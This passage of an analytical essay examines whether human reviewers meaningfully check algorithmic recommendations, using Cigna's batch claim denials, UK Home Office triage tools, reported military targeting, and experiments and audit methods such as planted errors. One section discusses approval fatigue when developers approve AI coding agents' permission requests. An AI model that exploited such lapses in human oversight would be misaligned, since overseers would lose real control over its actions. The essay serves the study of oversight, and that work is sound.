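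A reviewer's reason for an override is most informative when it is a fact that the software lacked and somebody else could verify, such as the stalking in María's case or a defendant's lack of money. If people with the same score have different outcomes when that fact is present, the override was based on knowledge. If a reviewer's overrides vary with defendants' race, or become more frequent after a frightening story in another case, they probably add noise or prejudice, however much thought went into them.

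Arrest figures can't show whether a reviewer was right to depart from a recommendation for reasons of fairness or proportion. She should instead have to state a lawful aim and apply it to everyone in the same position. By that test, the Virginia judges could justify their leniency towards young defendants but not their harsher treatment of Black defendants.

Careful review can also fail to improve decisions. A judge may read every file, think hard and override the algorithm sincerely, yet choose no better than chance. Her review is genuine, and it may well satisfy a court that asks whether a human really considered the case. But her diligence doesn't help the people she detains needlessly, and an agency can't rely on her to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

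## Time, workload and incentives of the reviewer

Most of the tests so far require establishing, or at least estimating, which recommendations were wrong, and often nobody can do that. Organisations usually do know how many cases each reviewer handled, how long each case took, and how much extra work it takes to reject a recommendation. These records can show that a real review was impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that one took place.

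### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna, a large US health insurer, kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness, and an algorithm flagged claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace, about 10 seconds for 50 claims.

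Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the PXDX system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and then a medical director. That process could cost a few hundred dollars, roughly what many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had been paying small claims without looking at them.

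In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. In an internal presentation, it described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review" and estimated that the change would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. According to the former employees, nobody opened the file before or after the change, so it affected only whether Cigna paid a claim that nobody had examined. Cigna presumably kept the doctor's signature because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

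Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It added that patients had already received the care by the time it reviewed the claims. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to The Hospitalist, two members have since sued, alleging that Cigna broke California's rule that reviews must be thorough, fair and objective.

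A claim that doesn't match Cigna's list can still depend on the patient's file, as Nick van Terheyden's did. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one was the purpose of the test. An outside doctor then read the record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The case weakens a better defence than the company's own, that a mismatch is enough to deny a claim if the list is medically sound. However, one case can't show how often the list was wrong.

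### How many files fit into a working day

An auditor can check a claim of genuine review without timing anyone, by working out how many files a reviewer could have read:

largest share of files read = working time / (number of cases × time needed to read one file)

One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, with no meetings or holidays, would have had 328 hours to review them. ProPublica gives no reading time, but at an assumed five minutes per file, the reviews would have taken about 10,000 hours.

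| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims per working day | about 2,950 |
| Most time available per claim | 9.8 seconds |
| Files she could read in 328 hours | about 3,940 |
| Largest share of claims she could have read | 3.3% |
| Full-time doctors needed to read them all | 31 |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the five-minute estimate. Even at one minute per file, she could have read at most about 16% of them. Unless she could tell which claims to open, she could have caught at most roughly the same share of the wrong denials.

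At 1.2 seconds each, the reviewer's 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours, or an hour per working day. So an impossible workload doesn't necessarily explain her speed. The system seems to have left her nothing to do except sign, which she could do quickly.

### What it costs to reject a recommendation

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on next, and how. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes a campaign group's year of freedom of information requests, which produced much of what the public knows about the tool. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

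The second rule is more ambiguous than the first. A longer period for second thoughts might make an official more willing to reject a recommendation, but it also leaves an official who accepts one too quickly with less time to correct the mistake.

The Home Office replies in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation has no automatic effect, because a member of staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The ministry also says that IPIC only helps staff decide which case to work on and never recommends whether to grant an application or bail.

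The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the ministry could withhold documents, not whether its staff review recommendations properly. The assurance that there is no target for acceptances doesn't rule out a target for the number of cases each official finishes, and Privacy International mentions "punishing targets" and backlogs. The extra step after an acceptance is a better answer because it gives someone a second chance to notice a problem, though it could be mere data entry.

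In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which helps decide whether migrants on bail must keep wearing GPS ankle tags. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), it objects that a reviewer can only accept or reject the second tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device the person carries. A reviewer who thinks neither is justified has no obvious way to record that. The tool also generates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time someone stays on an ankle tag, apparently without meaningful human involvement.

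The evidence shows that the procedure makes approval easier than rejection, but not how often officials approve without checking. Neither side has given an acceptance rate or the time officials spend per case, and Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still calls IPIC opaque.

### Twenty-second checks of military targets

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system said to have marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make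 sure the target was a man.

Abraham reported that the system's error rate was about 10%. Checking someone's sex can catch an error only when the software has picked a woman, so even an officer who did this check perfectly would have missed every man the software had picked by mistake.

The Israeli military (IDF) denies the central claim. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality.

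Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. Both describe software that compiles intelligence about people for an analyst, and they differ mainly over what the analyst does next. The army's statement also concerns what analysts are ordered to do, whereas the sources describe what they did, and officers can fail to carry out the independent examinations they are ordered to make.

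The anonymous testimony doesn't establish how long analysts spent on each target. Outsiders don't know how the six officers came to speak or whether their units were typical. The 20-second figure is someone's recollection and may describe the worst weeks. Similar accounts from several people make invention less likely, but the figure is still an estimate rather than a measurement. The army probably has records that would show the actual times, but without them the figure remains a serious allegation.

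If the testimony is accurate, lack of time was only part of the problem. The source called B., whom Common Dreams also quotes, spoke of checking dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, fifty checks take less than 17 minutes, so they would not have filled his shift, though he may have had a great deal of other work. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue probably all contributed. On B.'s numbers, his superiors' demands seem to matter at least as much as the number of targets he had to check.

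### How a queue of cases turns into approvals

A hypothetical caseworker starts the day with 60 recommendations, each of which she can accept with one click. She reads the first few files properly and finds nothing wrong, as she would expect with a tool that is usually right.

Suppose a reviewer doubts an algorithm's recommendation. She can accept it without giving a reason, but to reject it she has to write one down, and finding one that will satisfy her manager could take a quarter of an hour. She will therefore act on a strong doubt but let a weak one go. In signal detection terms, the extra work raises her criterion for rejecting a recommendation but doesn't change her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

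A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on a case and catches an error falls behind on the rest. If her manager counts only finished cases, she looks slow and gets no credit for catching the error. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica does not report a penalty for being slow, but a doctor who insisted on opening files would have stood out.

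The reviewer also has to think about blame. Like a Catalan validator, she is safer accepting a recommendation, because if she rejects a good one, the mistake is hers alone and her written reason is on file as evidence.

Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right to accept a recommendation, because nobody reopens the case unless the person affected complains, and few people do. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PXDX denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 out of 300,000 denials. Even when someone does appeal, the original reviewer may not hear the result. Van Terheyden's appeal went to a different doctor, so the one who signed the first denial may never have learned that it was wrong.

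After some months without bad news, a reviewer may start to feel that reading files is a waste of time, and she reads fewer of them. Her manager sees that she accepts nearly all of the tool's recommendations, concludes that the tool must be very accurate, and gives her 80 cases a day instead of 60. This can happen even if nobody has told her to approve without looking and she is neither lazy nor unusually trusting of computers.

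This account is plausible, and part of it fits what Skitka found about students who felt that the aid was responsible for the monitoring. But the cases of Cigna, the Home Office and the Israeli army don't show which condition weakens review the most, because each case combines several conditions and nobody varied them one at a time. If an agency stops requiring written reasons for rejections, its reviewers may still approve everything because they have no time to read.

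### Approving the requests of AI agents

Software developers now face a similar queue. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and many agents ask for permission before doing anything that might cause harm. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Because the company was worried about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, it let software screen many of the actions instead.

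Like any other agreement rate, the 93% approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The comparison is still useful because developers and caseworkers have different incentives. A developer has no approval quota, and if the agent deletes her files, she suffers for it and usually finds out soon. If developers do approve requests without reading them, frequent interruptions and an easy approval button may be enough to cause it, even without unequal blame or missing feedback.

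Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Someone who counted only approvals would have concluded that they had largely stopped overseeing the agent.

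### What time records leave open

If a reviewer spends too little time on a case to read the file, the review can't have depended on reading it. But a short review can be reasonable if the case is easy or the reviewer already knows it. A VioGén officer may confirm the computed level in five seconds after spending two hours with the woman. We can infer little from those five seconds about how well he knows her case, and we can't tell whether he thought about the level.

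Average review time doesn't show how reviewers divide their time between cases. Suppose one reviewer spends two seconds on each of 95 routine cases and ten minutes on each of the five that look odd, while another spends 32 seconds on every case. Their averages are almost identical, but only the first has time to examine a difficult file. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on each case and check whether reviewers slow down when the file contains something unusual.

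A long review time proves even less than a short one. The recorded time includes any time the reviewer spends answering the phone or at lunch with the file open, and it may leave out real work, such as a call to a witness before she opens the case on screen. Extra time also doesn't necessarily improve the decision, as Benk and Miller's word puzzles showed.

Time data are most useful for disproving an organisation's claims about its own reviews. If a company says its doctors read every file, but that would have taken 31 doctors and the company had fewer, the claim is false. If the reviewers did have enough time, the auditor still has to find out how they used it.

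### Who carries the responsibility

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner calls a system quasi-automated when an organisation adds a person to an essentially automatic process mainly to approve its output. The arrangement that Cigna's former employees describe fits this description. Wagner's own examples include social media moderators and border officers who search travellers flagged by software. The person's presence makes the decision look human and may leave that person liable for it, although the software and the working conditions largely determine the result.

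If the former employees' account is accurate, PXDX fits this description almost perfectly. VioGén fits it badly, even if officers never question the computed level, because their own answers produce that level. IPIC could fit well or badly, depending on what officials do before they click.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong in a complex system, its human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the control room operators, but an indicator light had misled them. The light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the valve had stayed open.

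After the Detroit arrest that Green describes, the police chief blamed his investigators, which fits Elish's argument well. The Cigna case fits only in part. Its doctors' names appeared on the denial letters and later in the press, but the members who sued over PXDX directed their complaint at the company's system.

Elish's idea can also excuse too much. A reviewer who had ten seconds per case and no access to the file could hardly have done better, and the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed her job. But an officer who had several minutes for each target and could have looked at the intelligence could have done more, even if his superiors asked for very little.

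## How to make review effective and check that it is

There are several ways to improve the design of a reviewer's job, but none will help someone who has ten seconds per case. An organisation should therefore start by hiring enough reviewers or giving them fewer cases. After that, the most researched change is to make reviewers think about a case before they see the recommendation.

### Recording a judgement first

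In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

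| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%. The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than a simple delay.

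Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings from the start, and the other saw them only after recording their own. Those who recorded first accepted 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. Where the correct answer was least in dispute, they were right slightly more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% versus 96%), though such small gaps could be chance.

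Recording their own judgments first took the radiologists no extra time, which surprised the researchers. But they then changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The AI was more accurate than either group, so this reluctance made them less accurate.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed written cases, seeing the AI's opinion first or second made little difference overall. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw it first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be chance. Without AI, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

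In the experiment closest to VioGén's subject, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing among the methods that help, but 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed used novices.

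One reason to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see a recommendation is that it gives auditors a record of unaided judgement, which few workplaces keep. A VioGén officer who has spent two hours with a woman could enter his own estimate of her risk in a few seconds, before the software calculates a level. The ministry would then know how often officers abandoned a higher estimate after seeing a lower level.

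### Explanations that reviewers can check

Many organisations would rather explain a recommendation than slow anyone down. But people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without judging its content, according to research cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). The physicians who followed wrong advice because it came with a citation may have treated the citation the same way.

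An explanation can help if it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people rely on the AI or check it depending on whether the expected gain from checking is worth the effort.

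Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding an explanation to the AI's answer in one reasoning task made people more confident but no more accurate. On questions from the US law school admission test, explanations from a language model led people to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones most often.

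A checkable explanation of a risk score could list the answers behind it and the points each one added. An officer who sees "no" beside "death threats" can compare that with what the woman told him. A fluent paragraph about why the case is rated "medium" gives him much less to compare.

### Training and written reasons

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Training should therefore concentrate on the kinds of error that people miss, and an organisation has to test its reviewers to find out which those are.

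Just showing people errors didn't help. Half of the participants began with three wrong suggestions and the other half with three correct ones, and the two groups did equally well afterwards. Someone probably needs to point out the mistake in a training case and explain it, though the experiment didn't test this. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no effect either. Green adds that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

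The experiment also isolated the effect of making rejection more work, which the Home Office case could not do. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. As signal detection theory predicts, the extra work raised their criterion for rejecting a figure. Accuracy was about the same, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without. If a missed error could leave a woman without protection, missing more of them is harmful even when accuracy stays the same.

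Requiring a reason for acceptance as well, as Eticas proposes for VioGén, would make accepting and rejecting a recommendation closer in effort. Beck and colleagues did not test this, and reviewers could easily paste "I agree with the assessment" into every file. Requiring one specific fact from the file, in a random tenth of acceptances, might work better. At two minutes each, this would take a caseworker with 60 acceptances a day 12 minutes, instead of two hours if every acceptance required it.

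### Sending reviewers the cases where they can help

Errors are easier to catch when they are more common. Suppose 500 of an agency's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a filter can pick out 1,000 cases that contain 300 of those errors. A reviewer with the sensitivity of 1.65 used earlier, who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, would catch about 85 errors if she reviewed all 10,000 cases. She would catch about 186 if she reviewed only the 1,000 selected cases.

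The drawback is that nobody looks for the other 200 errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food assistance programme. If AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach their target when staff review only flagged cases, and 25 do when staff also review some unflagged ones. Even if AI flags every detectable error, the numbers are 21 and 27. These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, but they support having staff also review a random sample of unflagged cases.

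If an organisation sends only some cases to reviewers, software alone decides the rest, and the organisation must meet the legal rules for automated decisions in those cases.

### Planted errors

Airports have the most developed system for testing whether people notice rare problems. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who fall below a minimum rate and make them pass a test before they return to work.

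The 88% may be too high. Officers rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. If officers learn to recognise the fake images, the test no longer measures how well they find weapons.

Tests can also make people better at the job. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 test displays with known targets. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. An agency that plants only arithmetic errors may therefore train its reviewers to look mainly for those.

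The set should include missing facts as well as false ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may find omissions hard too, as the students in Skitka's study did when their aid gave no prompt.

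Such on-the-job tests are less common outside airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them for the staff who check AI agents' work at leading AI companies, and says nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers.

### Reading the results of an audit

Suppose a benefits agency takes 500 closed claims whose correct outcome is well established. It attaches a wrong recommendation to 100 of them and a correct one to the other 400, then mixes all 500 claims into its reviewers' work over several months. The reviewers reject 30 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the correct ones. Their error-catch rate is 30% and their needless-override rate is 5%.

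With only 100 planted errors, the first figure is uncertain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range:

[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

Here p is 0.30, N is 100 and z is 1.96, so the range is about 22% to 40%. With 20 planted errors and 6 caught, the range would be 15% to 52%, too wide to be of much use. The formula also assumes the results are independent. If only five reviewers handled all 100 errors, the real uncertainty is greater.

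The low needless-override rate shows that the reviewers weren't just guessing. But if 500 of the agency's 10,000 real recommendations are wrong in similar ways, its reviewers leave about 350 uncorrected, with a range of 300 to 390.

To find out why, the agency can give the same claims to similar staff without any recommendation. If they decide 80% of the 100 claims correctly, the wrong recommendations are probably misleading reviewers. If they get only 35% right, the claims are too hard or the files contain too little information, and telling reviewers to trust the software less won't help.

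Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a pass mark, so the agency should choose one before the test, based on how much harm an uncorrected error does. If reviewers fall short, it can no longer present their approval as the reason the tool is safe. It then has to do four things:

1. Protect people while it fixes the problem, by adding a second check to the most serious decisions or suspending the recommendations.
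2. Find out whether reviewers lacked time, information, knowledge or permission, and change that.
3. Recheck past cases of the kinds reviewers missed, correct the wrong decisions and tell the people affected.
4. Repeat the test with new errors. If the result is still poor, it should stop using the tool for these decisions, or treat them openly as automated and meet the legal conditions for that.

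### When planting an error could hurt someone

A missed test image at an airport harms nobody, because the bag never contained a weapon. But if an officer missed a false "low" planted in a live VioGén case, a woman in danger could lose police protection. A false refusal of benefits could leave a family without money for food. Nobody should plant errors like these in a live case unless the system reliably restores the correct recommendation before anyone acts on the false one, and in VioGén even a short delay could be dangerous.

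Closed files and invented cases are safer, but reviewers may realise they are being tested and take more care than usual, so a good result may overstate their everyday performance. A bad result is still informative. Copied files also contain private information, which the agency should remove or disguise.

To treat reviewers fairly, the agency should tell them that tests take place, though not when, and should not discipline anyone over a few misses. It should also reveal each planted error soon afterwards, because reviewers who mistake planted errors for real ones might start rejecting good recommendations. In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors.

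### Second opinions, comparisons and feedback

Blind reassessment lets an agency check its reviewers without planting test cases. The agency draws a random sample of cases in which reviewers accepted the recommendation, and someone else judges the same files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Spain's forensic reassessments did not meet these conditions, because judges chose the cases and the forensic staff could see the risk level from the police assessment.

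Blinding matters because people who see the same advice tend to agree with each other. Among the veterinary radiologists, agreement (measured by a version of kappa) was 0.55 when they saw the AI's findings from the start and 0.49 when they recorded their own findings first. If a second assessor sees the recommendation, agreement with the first reviewer may just mean that both followed it.

Experts also disagree without any AI. The radiologists who labelled those X-rays agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44), partly because Fogliato and colleagues had chosen difficult images. So the agency needs two blind assessors for at least part of the sample. Suppose the first assessor differs from the accepted recommendation in 30 of 200 cases, or 15%. If the two assessors differ from each other in 12% of cases, most of those 30 differences may be ordinary disagreement. If they differ in only 2%, there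 is a real problem with the accepted recommendations.

Comparisons between reviewers work best when the agency assigns cases at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix. Even then, reviewers who would catch 30% of planted errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 2 to 10 out of 20 by chance. Ranking them on one such test would mostly measure luck. Managers learn more from a pattern that repeats over several rounds, or from a kind of error that nearly everyone misses.

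Agencies should then tell reviewers the results. Successful appeals and blind reassessments are a better basis for feedback than raw outcomes, because an override that prevented an assault can look needless when no assault occurs. Green also wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, which reviewers can't see in their own cases.

### Green's objection to relying on review at all

Green thinks better training and design could improve oversight but doubts they can make it effective. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions, which can be harder than making them.

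He also argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm by making faulty tools acceptable. For example, Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When critics raised its limitations, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. This let officials take credit for the software's strengths and answer complaints about its weaknesses by pointing to the staff.

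Green finds a similar contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. The court approved of risk scores because they could improve sentencing, yet upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use a score unless it may change some decisions, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

His alternative would require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would first have to explain in writing why the tool is acceptable in principle, suits the decision and makes accurate and fair predictions. It would also need evidence that staff can oversee the tool, first from experiments with members of the public and then from experiments with the staff themselves. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts,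 must approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

Policymakers still rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in recent US proposals for AI in government, including the White House's national policy framework and state bills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a related criticism of the EU AI Act, arguing that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene but not that they can still tell when they should.

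### What review offers besides catching errors

One reply is that people value human review for reasons largely unrelated to error rates. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond. Green acknowledges much of this, citing arguments that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision raises ethical questions, and that automation threatens due process when people can't inspect or challenge a decision.

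This is a good argument for a hearing, but some reviews, such as Uber's and Cigna's, don't include one. An agency that defends review on these grounds should show that reviewers hear from the people affected and answer what they say. It could show this even if reviewers caught only a modest share of errors, and catching a large share would not make up for failing to hear and answer people.

A second reply is that human review provides accountability, because a named official can give reasons in court and be held responsible, unlike software. But this works only if the official had a real choice and isn't there just to take the blame, a risk Elish warns about. Green would hold agency leaders responsible for adopting the tool, without completely excusing reviewers.

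The strongest reply is that no form can list everything that matters, as María's case showed. Such cases may be too rare to affect the average rate at which reviewers catch errors and still justify giving someone the power to depart from the score. Green's scheme allows for this, since he wants people to keep control of decisions that need a lot of discretion. He objects to using that discretion to excuse a tool that leaves out facts it could have included.

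His proposal has its own difficulties. Testing takes time, and if the tool is good, people keep getting worse decisions in the meantime. The existing process may never have faced a similar test. A trial can also mislead. Raji and Liu argue that judges may respond differently to scores they see in only some cases. An agency could reduce that problem if it gave the tool to some randomly chosen offices for all their cases, compared them with the rest, and planted the same test errors in both groups before extending the tool to everyone.
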